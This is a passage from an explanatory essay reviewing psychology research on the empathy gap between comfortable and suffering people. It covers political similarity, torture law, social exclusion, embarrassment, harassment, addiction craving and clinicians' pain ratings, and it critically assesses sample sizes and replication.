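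Research on thirst does support the idea that the effect ends quickly. In *Projection of visceral needs*, Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017) ran two studies to replicate and extend earlier work on how people project their needs onto others. Participants projected more thirst when the researchers had made them thirsty, but no effect remained once they had quenched their thirst. These studies concern other people's needs, so they fill part of the gap left by the interrogation ratings, but they don't show whether projecting thirst made anyone more accurate.

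Drinking removes thirst and also gives people a new experience, relief, while waiting ten minutes after ice water only lets the pain fade. Both had the same result, which makes it more likely that people's judgments depend on their present feeling and that recent familiarity with it adds little, at least for mild states. The shared result also fits the memory account.

### When the sufferer is a political opponent

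The gym study did not mention the lost hikers' politics, but O'Brien and Ellsworth gave their hiker political views in two experiments, one on a cold day in Michigan and one on thirst. *Polar Opposites* (2012), their article for lawyers and trial consultants in The Jury Expert, describes both.

The 120 students in the cold experiment were either in the university library or at a nearby bus stop, where the temperature averaged 6°F (about −14°C). They read the story of the lost hiker, who was either a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights or a right-wing Republican who opposed them. In the thirst experiment, 141 students ate crisps, crackers and other snacks, with or without a cup of water, and then read the same story. Students in both experiments judged the hiker's state and finally said whether their politics were similar to the hiker's.

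| Answer about the hiker | Student comfortable | Student cold or thirsty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cold is worst, similar politics | 57% | 94% |
| Cold is worst, different politics | 63% | 55% |
| Thirst is worst, similar politics | 20% | 71% |
| Thirst is worst, different politics | 26% | 37% |

The students also rated how cold or thirsty the hiker felt from 0 to 10, which avoids the problem of making people choose between discomforts. When the hiker had similar politics, the average cold rating rose from 5.50 indoors to 7.81 outdoors, and the average thirst rating rose from 5.43 to 7.46 among students who had gone without water. Based on the printed standard deviations, these effects are about 1.4 and 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. When the hiker had opposing politics, the ratings rose by only 0.09 and 0.29 points.

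O'Brien and Ellsworth say that perceived dissimilarity eliminated the effect of the students' own states. For cold, the results show almost no difference between the groups. The thirst results are less clear, because the groups differed by 11 percentage points. With roughly 35 students in each group, the margin of error would be about 22 points either way, so the true effect could have been zero or fairly large. It was very probably smaller than the 51-point effect for a similar hiker.

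Comfortable students didn't discount an opponent's suffering. Indoors, they thought a hiker with opposing politics would feel just as cold as one who shared their views (5.67 and 5.50), and students who had drunk water gave almost identical ratings for thirst. These ratings count against the explanation that students thought people on the other side were tougher. The hiker's politics instead changed whether students' own discomfort affected their estimates.

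The students were randomly assigned to read about a Democrat or a Republican, but whether the hiker resembled them depended on their own politics. If most of the students leaned left, the dissimilar hiker was usually a Republican, and the result could partly reflect how these students thought about Republicans. Ahn and colleagues used a general sense of similarity instead of party politics, and found that thirsty people projected their thirst more onto someone they felt was like them, so the pattern is less likely to depend on one campus or one party.

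Neither experiment can show whether students misjudged the similar hiker or the political opponent, because the hiker was fictional. Big Think introduced the research with the remark that politics makes people callous, but the abstract it quotes says the cold students "overestimated" how much cold bothered other people. If they did, those who judged an opponent avoided the error, and political distance made them more accurate. If the cold students were instead right about the similar hiker, the others failed to appreciate what an opponent was going through. The interrogation paper attributes a very similar difference to error by the comfortable group, based on its fourth experiment. This gives some support to the second, less flattering reading, but only by analogy, since standing outside in Chicago is much milder than being lost in winter without a coat.

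O'Brien and Ellsworth warn, based on their results, that having lawmakers try interrogation methods may not improve policy. Lawmakers might feel the pain and still not project it onto suspected terrorists, and having survived the test, they might accept the practice more readily. Nobody tested this prediction on lawmakers, but it exposes a weakness in the interrogation experiments. Participants who rate the pain they themselves would feel aren't judging an enemy, as an official ruling on a prisoner may be.

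O'Brien and Ellsworth also asked 62 students, either before or after lunch, what share of a university's budget should go towards good food on campus. Hungry students wanted 19% for their own university, Michigan, compared with 11% among those who had eaten. For Ohio State, a rival, both groups said about 11%. O'Brien and Ellsworth take this as further evidence that people don't project their own painful experiences onto outsiders. A simpler explanation is that the students would eat the food at Michigan but not at Ohio State.

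### Have the findings held up?

No direct replication of the gym study or the interrogation experiments seems to be on record. The *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, maintained by the open-science organisation FORRT, covers 4,406 original findings. Its list for *Psychological Science*, which published both the interrogation experiments and O'Brien and Ellsworth's, includes neither, and its list for *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* does not include the gym study. The index is incomplete, so one of these studies may have been replicated without being listed.

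More than half of the replication attempts that FORRT lists for findings published in *Psychological Science* between 2008 and 2014 failed. This sample is biased, because researchers tend to repeat findings they already doubt. Still, studies that later failed to replicate often had small groups and large effects, and the experiments on interrogation and political opponents had at least the small groups.

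The general finding that people's own states affect their estimates of how others feel is better supported than any single experiment. O'Brien and Ellsworth reproduced the pattern from the gym with cold and with thirst, and Ahn and colleagues, a different research group, found it again with thirst. There is much less evidence that comfortable judges are the ones who misjudge pain. Of these experiments, only the fourth interrogation study compared the estimates with reports from people in the situation, and it is the one that most needs repeating.

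### What this means for the legal definition of torture

Almost all laws against torture define it by how severe the pain is. The United Nations Convention against Torture, which more than 150 countries have ratified, refers to "severe physical or mental pain or suffering". Someone therefore has to estimate severity before the law can apply, so Nordgren and colleagues think the empathy gap makes the law's idea of torture too narrow.

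In their law article, McDonnell and colleagues criticise the legal standard in terms psychologists use for measuring instruments. A reliable instrument gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. They consider the standard unreliable because jurisdictions interpret and apply it so differently, and invalid because of the empathy gap and officials' bias in favour of their own country. More consistent rulings wouldn't make it valid, because comfortable judges could all agree on a figure that was too low.

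McDonnell also draws a practical conclusion, based on the distinction lawyers make between acts that are wrong in themselves and acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them. People should stay well away from the first kind, such as rape, whether or not a statute spells them out. The second kind is different. If a zoning rule bans buildings over 90 feet, there is nothing wrong with putting up one of 89 feet. An interrogator can't measure suffering the way a builder measures height, and Carnegie Mellon University quotes McDonnell as saying that with torture "any attempt to hew close to the legal standard risks crossing the line", because the line depends so much on who is looking.

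A government could ban named methods outright, so that the official wouldn't have to estimate the severity of each case. But somebody would still have to decide which methods to ban, and that person would probably be warm and rested, and so might underestimate how severe cold or sleep deprivation is.

McDonnell's advice to keep well away from the legal line on torture holds even if nobody knows which group is wrong, because reasonable people's estimates change when they have an arm in cold water or have had a long day at work. The stronger claim, that the law systematically permits torture, is true only if the comfortable judges are mistaken. The direct evidence that they are comes from tests of 67 people using one kind of cold.

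## Experiments on social exclusion and fear of embarrassment

The solitary confinement experiment used exclusion from a game as a stand-in for isolation. Psychologists often make people feel excluded with Cyberball, a computer game in which a player tosses a virtual ball back and forth with two others who seem to be people but are controlled by the computer. In the fair version, the player receives a third of the throws, and in the excluding version only a tenth.

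Being left out of even a few throws in a ball-tossing game with strangers hurts. *Is Ostracism by a Despised Outgroup Really Hurtful?* describes a direct replication of a 2007 study, in which exclusion did not hurt significantly less when it came from a group that the player despised. An onlooker who assumes that people don't mind being ignored by those they despise is therefore mistaken.

Researchers can easily leave volunteers out of a game or ask them to dance in front of a class. In some of these experiments, they can therefore compare people's guesses with a real person's feelings or decisions, which they could not do with the hiker stories.

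### Left out of the game

*Empathy Gaps for Social Pain* (Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald, 2011) reports five experiments with Cyberball. In one, people played the fair version, the excluding version or nothing, and then rated how they would feel after five unpleasant events, using an 11-point scale of faces in increasing pain. Two of the events were rejections (close friends hold a party without inviting them, and someone turns them down for a date), and the others were a bad grade, a spider in the bed and a stolen wallet. According to Live Science's *'Empathy Gap'*, excluded players rated the rejections 4.6 on average, compared with 3.7 for fairly treated players. The ratings of the other events did not differ.

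These players were judging their own imagined states. A bad mood doesn't explain the result well, since it should have made the spider and the wallet seem worse too. To check whether any blow to self-esteem would have the same effect, Nordgren and colleagues had some people play the fair version, then told them it had been a test of memory and intelligence and that they had scored below average. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) reports that these people rated rejection much as other fairly treated players did. But a poor test score doesn't bring rejection to mind, so excluded players may have given higher ratings because they were thinking about exclusion rather than because they felt excluded.

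The memory experiment has a better benchmark, because Nordgren and colleagues could check each player's memory against that player's own earlier rating. Players rated their mood straight after the game and tried to recall it a week later. Those who had played the fair version remembered accurately, while excluded players remembered a significantly better mood than they had reported. Comparing each person's answers with their own largely avoids the problem in the ice water experiment, where different groups may have used the pain scale differently. The result is good evidence that comfortable judges are the ones who err, at least about mild social pain.

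The result doesn't show why they erred. Players may have forgotten how bad they felt, or their ordinary mood a week later may have biased their answers towards that mood. Researchers could test these explanations by excluding some players again just before asking them to recall how they had felt. If present feelings are responsible, those players should remember a worse mood than the others.

Nordgren and colleagues also recruited middle-school teachers, who deal with bullying in their job. After playing one version or the other, the teachers read about a boy called Roger who bullied a girl called Anna for being overweight, shouting "earthquake" as she walked past. Excluded teachers thought Anna was in more pain and wanted the school to give her and other bullied pupils more support. They also wanted a harsher punishment for Roger. Their average rating was 4.8 on a scale from 1 (none) to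 7 (the school's maximum), compared with 3.8 among fairly treated teachers. Live Science also gives ratings of Anna's pain, 5.5 and 4.3, but attributes them to a separate experiment on students. Kellogg Insight lists no such experiment among the five, so these may be the teachers' ratings.

A full point is a large change in a disciplinary decision after only a few minutes of a computer game. Some of it may have come from irritation, since a teacher whom two strangers have just ignored might be more inclined to punish somebody, but irritation wouldn't obviously raise the estimate of Anna's pain. Anna is fictional, so nobody can say which teachers judged her pain correctly, and even a teacher who underestimated it might have chosen the fairer punishment for Roger.

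### Watching a teammate, watching an opponent

Only one of the five experiments tested judgements of a real person's present pain. One participant played the excluding version while another looked on. Half the onlookers believed the player was on their team, and half believed the player was on a different team. Afterwards, the player reported how much it had hurt and the onlooker estimated it. Onlookers from the other team guessed too low, while teammates' estimates did not differ statistically from the players' reports.

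Nobody had excluded the teammates, so people evidently don't have to go through an experience to judge it well. This is hard to reconcile with Loewenstein's remark that people can only empathise with pain while directly experiencing it. Kellogg Insight attributes the result to teammates identifying with the player and so feeling the pain themselves. *Vicarious ostracism* (Wesselmann, Williams and Hales, 2013) reviews early research on whether observers can feel social pain in this way. If they can, the teammates were also in a hot state from watching, and projection bias would predict that they'd judge the player's pain about right.

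But the difference could also have come from rivalry. *Us and Them* (2011), a review of research on empathy between groups, reports that people respond less to the suffering of outsiders and that competition can even make them enjoy it. Every onlooker in the experiment had a team, so the results don't show whether loyalty raised one group's estimates or rivalry lowered the other's.

An official ruling on a prisoner is supposed to be on neither team. If rivalry causes the error, an impartial official might do fairly well. But if people need loyalty to the sufferer to avoid the error, impartiality makes an official less accurate. That would be a serious problem for any theory that requires one judge to be both impartial and fully able to imagine what others feel. An experiment with neutral onlookers could settle which explanation is right. The lost hiker studies slightly favour the first, since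 comfortable students judged the hiker to be just as cold whether the hiker was a political opponent or an ally. However, those students only read a story and weren't competing with anyone.

I would also be careful with the word "accurate" here.

Averages can match even when individual guesses are poor. If every teammate had guessed the same middling number, the group would have been right on average without knowing which players minded most. Teammates may also have given high ratings out of solidarity, and would then overestimate the pain of a player who didn't care.

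### Exclusion can also numb people

Other experiments suggest that exclusion makes people less responsive to others. In *Alone but feeling no pain*, people who received a supposedly diagnostic forecast of a lonely life became less sensitive to physical pain. They also expected to feel less joy or misery about the result of a football match, and empathised less with another person.

*Social Exclusion Down-Regulates Pain Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses* describes a Cyberball experiment in which researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity while people looked at pictures of body parts in painful or harmless situations. Early responses differed between the two kinds of picture whether or not people had been excluded. At a later stage, excluded people responded less strongly to the painful pictures than included people did. The paper describes earlier behavioural findings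 on exclusion and empathy for pain as inconsistent.

Some of these findings may not actually conflict. The pictures showed physical pain, whereas Nordgren and colleagues found higher ratings only for exclusion, and a weaker brain response isn't the same as a lower estimate of how much something hurts. The results from the forecast of a lonely life are harder to reconcile. That forecast is much more severe than being left out of a few throws, so perhaps mild exclusion makes people more alert to exclusion and severe exclusion numbs them. This is a guess, but it fits Loewenstein's view that intense states turn people's attention to themselves.

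There seems to be no recorded replication of the five experiments. The replication with the despised group supports only their starting point, that being excluded in Cyberball hurts.

### Dancing for five dollars

In *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) compared people's guesses with decisions that others really had to make. They asked 270 students in a large lecture hall whether they would dance alone on stage for one minute, to Rick James's "Super Freak", for $5. For half the students the offer was real, and the instructor would pick some of those who agreed. The other half knew the offer was hypothetical. All the students also predicted how a randomly selected student who faced the real offer would answer.

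| Who answered, and about whom | Would dance for $5 | Lowest acceptable price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real offer, about themselves | 8% | $52.88 |
| Imagined offer, about themselves | 31% | $21.07 |
| Imagined offer, about another student | 36% | $12.71 |
| Real offer, about another student | 31% (probably 16%) | $19.22 |

Students who only imagined the offer thought others were more than four times as willing to dance as they were. Bravado might explain what they said about themselves, but not why they thought a stranger would dance.

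The paper gives 31% for the last row, but this is almost certainly a misprint. No whole number of the 132 students in that group comes to the printed 31.01%, but 40 of the 129 students in the other group does, and that is the figure for their predictions about themselves. The paper's significance tests fit 21 students out of 132, or 16%. If that is the correct figure, facing a real offer to perform removed most of the error in people's guesses about others, whereas the printed figure would mean it hardly helped. Even so, students who faced the real offer guessed prices little more than a third as high as others in their position wanted.

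An earlier experiment in the same paper had a similar result. Students were offered $5 to mime something, such as a blender or a willow tree, in front of the class. Of those who might actually be called on to do it, 15% agreed. Students who only imagined the offer predicted that 43% would agree, and those who faced it predicted 39%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who faced the performance also misjudged others who faced it. Projection bias alone can't explain this error, because their states matched. The tired workers' states matched too, and their guesses about each other were accurate on average. Van Boven and colleagues attribute the error to a common belief that other people are less easily embarrassed. People tend to hide embarrassment, so they feel their own nerves but see others looking calm. In the dual judgment model, they go wrong when they adjust for differences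 between themselves and others. A frightened official could make the same mistake about a prisoner who looks calm.

The students also rated how much they had thought about the money and about what the audience would think of them. Those who faced the real offer thought less about the money but did not reliably think more about the audience. Fear seems to have worked mainly by making them think less about the money, which was their reason to say yes. People can easily miss this effect in advance, because they can imagine their classmates staring at them and still give the $5 its usual weight.

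Students' guesses about another person's price closely followed their own price. After Van Boven and colleagues controlled for students' own prices, what students believed the other person was thinking about made no reliable difference to their guesses. This supports the idea that people predict others' reactions by starting from their own. But as in the gym study, students answered near-identical questions side by side, which may have made their answers more similar.

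A follow-up tested whether emotion itself improves predictions. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that students who felt fear or anger after watching film clips predicted their own future reluctance to perform much more accurately. This counts against the idea that people overestimate their courage only because they answer hypothetical questions carelessly, since a film clip doesn't make the question less hypothetical. But anger is different from embarrassment, and in the Cyberball experiments one unpleasant experience couldn't substitute for another. Perhaps any bad feeling makes people less keen to go on stage, which would make their predictions more accurate without giving them any insight into stage fright.

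### Imagined and real reactions to harassment

In 1991, the law professor Anita Hill testified that Clarence Thomas, then a US Supreme Court nominee, had sexually harassed her years earlier. Many people doubted her because she had not complained at the time, and many women said they would certainly have reported him.

In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) tested that kind of confidence. They asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a 32-year-old man asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. Most (62%) said they would ask him why he wanted to know or tell him the question was inappropriate. Another 28% expected to walk out or confront him rudely, and 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question. While 27% expected to feel angry, only 2% expected to feel afraid.

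Woodzicka and LaFrance then staged the interview with fifty women who believed they were applying for a job as a research assistant, and filmed them with a hidden camera. The interviewer asked each woman, at random, either the harassing questions or equally surprising ones, such as whether people found her morbid. The harassed women reported fear, which hardly anyone in the first study had expected to feel. Diekmann, Walker and colleagues (2013), in *Double Victimization in the Workplace*, say that none of them refused to answer, walked out, reported the interviewer or told him it was none of his business. If about 25 women heard the harassing questions, the true rate of such reactions could be as high as 14%, which is still far below 68%.

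Mind Hacks' *Why women don't report sexual harassment* (2017) mentions the women's fake smiles, presumably meant to appease the interviewer, and suggests that "fear" is an odd word for something closer to social discomfort. Whatever the right word is, the women who imagined the interview underestimated the feeling, and far more of them expected to feel anger than fear. This difference matters because anger prepares people to object more than fear does.

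The comparison is between different women, and only those in the staged interview had a job to gain. Silence may be more common when the man asking the questions also decides who gets the job. Woodzicka and LaFrance cite a 1999 laboratory study of an encounter with sexism in which 45% of the women who thought of a confrontational reply said nothing openly, so more than half spoke up. But people can overestimate their courage even when they are not the target. PsyPost's *When it comes to reporting sexual harassment* describes research in which people said they would call out or report harassment, but often failed to do so after observing it.

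### Blaming people who stay silent

These mistaken predictions may also make people harsher towards victims. In two studies by Diekmann and colleagues, the more forcefully participants thought they would confront a harasser, the more they condemned a woman who had stayed passive, and the less willing they were to recommend her for a job or work with her. This is only a correlation, and people with strict views about standing up for oneself might be more likely both to predict that they would confront a harasser and to condemn someone who didn't.

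In two further studies, before judging the woman, some participants learned about motives that a harassed person is likely to have, and others recalled a time when someone had intimidated them at work and they had done nothing. Both groups condemned her less. They may have done so because they had revised their ideas of how they would behave themselves, but hearing about her motives could simply have given participants a reason to excuse her.

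In another of the studies, participants who reflected on motives that people have in the real situation but usually overlook predicted that they would behave more passively, which is closer to what harassed women really do. So part of the error may have little to do with failing to imagine fear. A calm person can take an applicant's need for the job into account without feeling anything.

Courts have made much the same error as the participants. According to Woodzicka and LaFrance, they have routinely treated a woman's toleration of harassment as a sign that it was not entirely unwelcome. American law has also used a "reasonable woman" standard, based on how a representative woman would react. Jurors who apply it by considering what they would do themselves will probably imagine objecting, and may then take a real woman's silence as evidence that no harm was done.

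## Craving, hunger and blame for giving in

Women who wrongly predicted that they would confront a harassing interviewer may never have been through such an interview. Inexperience can't explain why smokers who have just had a cigarette also underestimate the urge to smoke, since someone who smokes ten a day has felt it thousands of times. If people misjudge even their own familiar cravings, a policy maker who has never been addicted may misjudge an addict's even more, and may blame addicts for failing at something that only looks easy. Researchers have tested some steps of this argument only on people judging themselves.

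### Smokers and heroin users predict their own craving

Michael Sayette and colleagues describe the main experiment on smoking in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008). Their 98 participants smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and weren't interested in quitting, according to Cancer Research UK's *Nicotine cravings hit harder than people imagine* (2008). A hot group went without smoking for 12 hours and then held a lit cigarette they weren't allowed to smoke. A cold group smoked until the session began and held a roll of tape. Both groups named the smallest payment they would accept to delay smoking for five minutes at a second session. At that session, everyone would have gone 12 hours without smoking and would be holding a lit cigarette.

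At the second session, the smokers could change their price. Nearly half of the cold group raised it, compared with a quarter of the hot group, according to the University of Pittsburgh press release *Trouble Quitting?* The hot group serves as a baseline because some people will ask for more money whenever they can. If the experiment's three groups, one of which attended only the second session, were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 23 percentage points either way, so these percentages alone barely establish an effect. But the increase in the amount requested was also significant in the cold group and not in the hot group. Because the smokers predicted their own future state and then experienced it, the result shows which group was wrong.

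Badger and colleagues measured the gap in dollars among people with a more severe addiction. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes their study of 13 heroin users who had stopped using and were taking buprenorphine, a substitute. The patients made real choices between cash and an extra dose in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Just after a dose, they valued the extra one at a median of $35. Just before a dose, when they were craving, they valued it at $60. At another stage, craving patients valued an extra dose they could have immediately at $75.

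If $75 is roughly what a dose is worth to someone who is craving, patients predicted less than half of that when they were satisfied. They came closer when they were craving but were still too low, so being in the state may not have removed the error completely. With only 13 patients, one or two could shift a median noticeably. But the same patients gave both valuations, so differences between patients can't explain the gap.

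Van Boven and colleagues credit this finding to an earlier paper, but Giordano, Bickel and colleagues (2002), in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin*, measured something else, in what were probably the same 13 patients. They asked how quickly a reward loses value as people have to wait longer for it. The patients took five days' worth of buprenorphine at once, which wears off by the fifth day and leaves mild withdrawal symptoms. In eight sessions, four before a dose and four after one, they chose between immediate and delayed amounts of hypothetical money or heroin, with delays from one week to 25 years. Giordano and colleagues fitted the choices to the formula

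$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD},$$

where $V$ is the present value of an amount $A$ that will arrive after a delay $D$, and $k$ measures impatience. If $k$ is 0.1 per week, $1,000 in ten weeks is worth $500 now. If $k$ rises to 0.3, it is worth only $250.

Patients in withdrawal had a higher $k$ for money as well as for heroin. So withdrawal may make people less patient in general and also make the drug more attractive, and a calm person would need to foresee both changes. Nobody in this study predicted a future state, however, so it isn't direct evidence of an empathy gap. Withdrawal also may not always make people less patient. The review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* lists several studies in which smokers who had gone without cigarettes were no more impatient than usual.

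### Confidence in one's own self-control

People who underestimate a craving may also overestimate how easily they will resist it. In his doctoral thesis, *Thinking about Feeling*, Nordgren (2007) reports an experiment with 69 smokers. Some smoked shortly before answering questions about quitting. The others abstained for at least two hours, then watched a film clip of people smoking while holding an unlit cigarette in their own mouths. On a scale from 1 to 7, the satisfied smokers rated their ability to quit at 3.86 and the craving smokers at 3.04. The satisfied smokers also agreed more strongly that they would no longer smoke in three years (5.27 versus 4.46).

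The smokers' answers don't show who was right. Another of Nordgren's experiments gives better evidence, because people had to act on their confidence. Hungry and recently fed people each chose a snack and could earn money by not eating it for a week. Fed people generally took their favourite, whereas hungry people tended to take one they liked less, and more of the hungry people earned the money. The fed people could also have taken a snack that was easier to resist, but they seem not to have done so because they didn't expect to be tempted.

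Loewenstein suggests that if smokers can't appreciate their own craving between cigarettes, people who have never smoked are even less likely to. Nordgren cites a 1994 study by Lynch and Bonnie that fits this idea. Among high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% expected to be smoking five years later, and 43% were. Ordinary optimism could explain much of that error, though, since teenagers may expect to give up many habits that they end up keeping.

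### Explaining someone else's lapse

In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, van der Pligt, van Harreveld and Nordgren studied how people explain behaviour rather than how they predict it. The first experiment involved 78 Amsterdam students, some of whom spent 10 or 20 minutes memorising nine-digit numbers. All of them then read about another student who did badly in a test after studying less than he had planned. He said he had been tired, and his parents suggested other reasons, such as a lack of motivation. The participants rated how much each factor had influenced him, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

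| Explanation for the student's result | No memory task | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| He was tired | 4.00 | 4.82 | 5.54 |
| He lacked discipline, motivation or willpower | 4.78 | 4.44 | 3.56 |

Rested participants put more weight on the student's character than on his tiredness, and the most tired participants did the reverse. The steady change also counts against the idea that the memory task merely made participants think about tiredness, because 10 minutes of the task should have done that as well as 20. In a second experiment, the researchers asked rested participants to answer as if they were tired, but these participants still put more weight on the student's character than tired participants did.

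The student was fictional, so nobody can say how much tiredness affected him. A third experiment allows a rough check, because people explained their own past performance. Forty students tried to memorise 12-digit numbers with an arm in ice water. About ten minutes later, the researchers told them, falsely, that they had remembered only 30% of the digits, and asked them why. Half gave their explanations with an arm back in the ice water. These students rated the ice water's influence on their performance at 5.40, compared with 4.42 among the comfortable students, and put less weight on their own character (3.81 compared with 4.53).

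The ice water had made the task harder. Students whose arms were in it remembered about 46% of the digits, compared with about 53% for a group without pain. A score of 30% was 23 points below the comparison group's average, but the water accounted for only about 7 of those points. The students couldn't have known this, but those who were in pain again and blamed mainly the water were not clearly more accurate than those who also blamed themselves. Nordgren accepts that people in a hot state may exaggerate its past influence, and that these experiments don't show which group was right.

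### Judging people who give in

Attributing a lapse to someone's character differs slightly from condemning them for it. In four further experiments, published in 2007, the same researchers asked people what they thought of someone who had acted on impulse.

In the experiment on hunger, 49 students watched a video of a man who mutters that he is starving, then eats four cheeseburgers in three and a half minutes and gets food on his face. Some had eaten a full meal within the past hour. Others had gone at least four hours without food and sat in a cubicle that smelled of fresh popcorn. On 7-point scales, the hungry students rated the man himself more favourably than the fed students did (3.35 versus 2.79) and felt less contempt for him (4.23 versus 4.96). The researchers also secretly filmed the students' faces, and the hungry students showed less distaste. The two groups' ratings of the man's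 behaviour did not differ reliably.

A simpler explanation is that people who have just eaten find it unpleasant to watch someone bolt down four cheeseburgers, so their faces might show disgust at the food and not a moral judgement. This doesn't explain the experiment on tiredness, in which 102 students read about a mother who had been up most of the night with a teething baby. She shouted racist abuse at a cashier who refused to sell her baby formula because she was five cents short. Tired students rated her behaviour at 2.73, compared with 2.02 among rested students, and felt more compassion for her (4.35 compared with 3.66).

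Another experiment, with 149 students, tested whether discomfort of any kind makes people lenient. Hungry students judged the man with the cheeseburgers more kindly than tired students did, while tired students were kinder to the mother. So the leniency seems to depend on sharing the particular state. But a more lenient judgement isn't necessarily more accurate. The cashier had done nothing to deserve the mother's abuse, and tired students may have understood her better while giving too little thought to him. Nordgren also points out that average ratings rarely rose above the midpoint of the scale even among people who shared the state, so they were less critical but not approving.

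The researchers propose that calm people blame those who give in to urges because they think urges are easy to control. They tested this directly in only one experiment, in which 78 men judged something sexual they had done and regretted. Men who had just watched an erotic film reported less control over sexual urges, and judged their past behaviour less harshly, than men who had watched a fashion show. The difference in perceived control statistically accounted for part of the difference in judgement, though this result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Elsewhere in the thesis, Nordgren writes as if this explanation had also been confirmed for the man with the cheeseburgers, but the hunger experiment did not measure beliefs about control.

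### From craving to drug policy

Van Boven and colleagues' example of a policy maker who underestimates craving, and so expects too much of addicts, depends on a chain of four claims. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Claim | People judging themselves | People judging others |
|---|---|---|
| Calm people underestimate craving | Smokers and opioid patients | Only related evidence, from tiredness and thirst |
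| So they think it is easy to control | Smokers, dieters and men judging sexual urges | Indirect: rested people blame a student's willpower |
| So they blame people who give in | Men judging their own sexual regrets | Harsher opinions about hunger and tiredness, but no measure of perceived control |
| So they favour harsher punishment or policy | None | None |

None of these studies asked a calm person to judge someone who was craving a drug. The best evidence for the first claim about other people is still Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's finding that fresh workers overestimated how willing tired workers would be to continue. That makes it plausible that non-smokers underestimate a smoker's craving, but the workers were counting symbols for a bonus, which is very different from heroin withdrawal.

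The harassment studies add some support for the third claim, because people who expected to confront a harasser were harsher on a woman who had stayed silent. In a similar study, researchers could ask people how easily they would resist a drug, and then how much they blame an addict who relapsed.

The step from individual blame to policy is the weakest. In the experiments on lost hikers, students largely stopped using their own discomfort as a guide when the hiker was a political opponent. Policy makers may see heroin users as even less like themselves, so craving a cigarette might not make a policy maker more sympathetic to them. Policy makers can also look up relapse rates instead of having to imagine the craving.

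A better understanding of craving would not necessarily lead to lenient laws. If people who have never smoked can't foresee how hard it will be to stop, that is a reason to make cigarettes harder for them to buy. The same finding can support both stricter rules on selling a drug and gentler treatment of people already addicted to it. A policy maker might also favour punishment as a deterrent without believing that addicts are especially blameworthy.

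### How much control addicts keep

Calm people may sometimes be right about how much control addicts have, though the argument so far assumes they overestimate it. The psychologist Gene Heyman argues that addiction is a choice and works like other choices in which an immediate reward outweighs long-term gains. Lewis (2011), a neuroscientist, replies that disease versus choice is a false dichotomy. In his account, repeated drug use makes the brain respond more strongly to anything associated with the drug, and craving peaks when the drug becomes available. This helps explain how addicts make impulsive choices, without implying that they make no choices.

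Some of the evidence for control comes from studies of craving. Giordano and colleagues required their patients to stay off illicit opioids and tested their urine at clinic visits. The 13 who finished met these conditions for eight weeks, even though they had been dependent for about 12 years on average and had been injecting around five bags of heroin a day. Another 13 dropped out or failed to stay abstinent. Those who finished had sought treatment and had buprenorphine to help them, so their results don't show what an untreated user could do.

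People who were craving would still accept money to wait or go without, which also suggests that their urges were not irresistible. A typical patient in Badger's study would give up an immediate extra dose for more than $75 while craving, and Sayette's smokers could name a payment for waiting five minutes. In Lynch and Bonnie's study, more than half of the occasional smokers had stopped within five years, although over 70% of those who had smoked a pack a day were still smoking.

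But people who can resist an urge may find it very hard to do so. The satisfied patients knew that an extra dose was worth something, but they priced it at less than half of what it was worth to them when they were craving. A calm judge could make the same mistake about an addict. The judge could be right that the addict had a choice but greatly underestimate how hard it was to refuse. If people deserve less blame when resisting is harder, that judge will blame the addict too much, even if some blame is fair.

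Resisting once is also much easier than resisting every time. Suppose someone has ten urges a day and independently resists each with a probability of 99%. The chance of getting through a week without giving in is $0.99^{70}$, or about 50%. An observer who sees only the lapse may conclude that this person has little self-control, although they resist almost every urge. The fact that someone else got through the week, even the judge, doesn't show that this person has little self-control. People who have overcome a difficulty can be especially hard on those who haven't.

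## Clinicians, relatives and patients: errors in both directions outside the laboratory

Hospital patients, unlike the lost hikers and the bullied schoolgirl, are real and can say how they feel. Since the 1960s, researchers have compared patients' ratings of their own pain with ratings by the people looking after them. Professionals usually give lower ratings, as the cold-to-hot empathy gap predicts. But healthy people tend to make the opposite error about serious long-term illness, expecting far more misery than patients report.

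### Two ratings of the same pain

In a typical study, a patient rates their pain from 0 to 10, and a nurse or doctor separately rates how much pain they think the patient is in at that moment. *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers* (Prkachin, Solomon and Ross, 2007) distinguishes bias, which is rating pain too low or too high overall, from sensitivity, which is the ability to tell more pain from less. The empathy gap is mainly a claim about bias. A nurse who takes two points off every patient's pain is biased but perfectly sensitive, and still knows who needs help first, while a nurse who writes down 5 for everyone has no sensitivity.

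In a widely cited 1983 study by Teske and colleagues, nurses rated patients' pain lower than the patients did, significantly so when the pain was chronic. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.38, so the nurses' ratings accounted for about 14% of the variation in the patients' ratings.

These comparisons assume that the patient's rating is accurate. Patients know their own pain as nobody else does, but they have reasons to report more or less than they feel. In *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting*, some people said they gave low ratings because they thought they tolerated pain better than others. One under-reported pain because they believed the doctor knew better how much it really hurt. A patient who wants stronger medicine has a reason to over-report it.

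Self-report is good evidence that a patient feels worse than yesterday, but weaker evidence that one patient's 7 is the same as another's. Prkachin and colleagues accept that researchers disagree about whether self-report should be the gold standard, and they use "underestimation" only to mean that the observer's number is lower than the patient's. Random differences in how people use the scale would make observers' numbers too high about as often as too low, so they wouldn't produce a consistent shortfall. But a systematic difference could, for example if a burns nurse reserves 10 for the worst pain on the ward while a patient uses it for the worst pain they have ever felt.

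### How far short professionals fall

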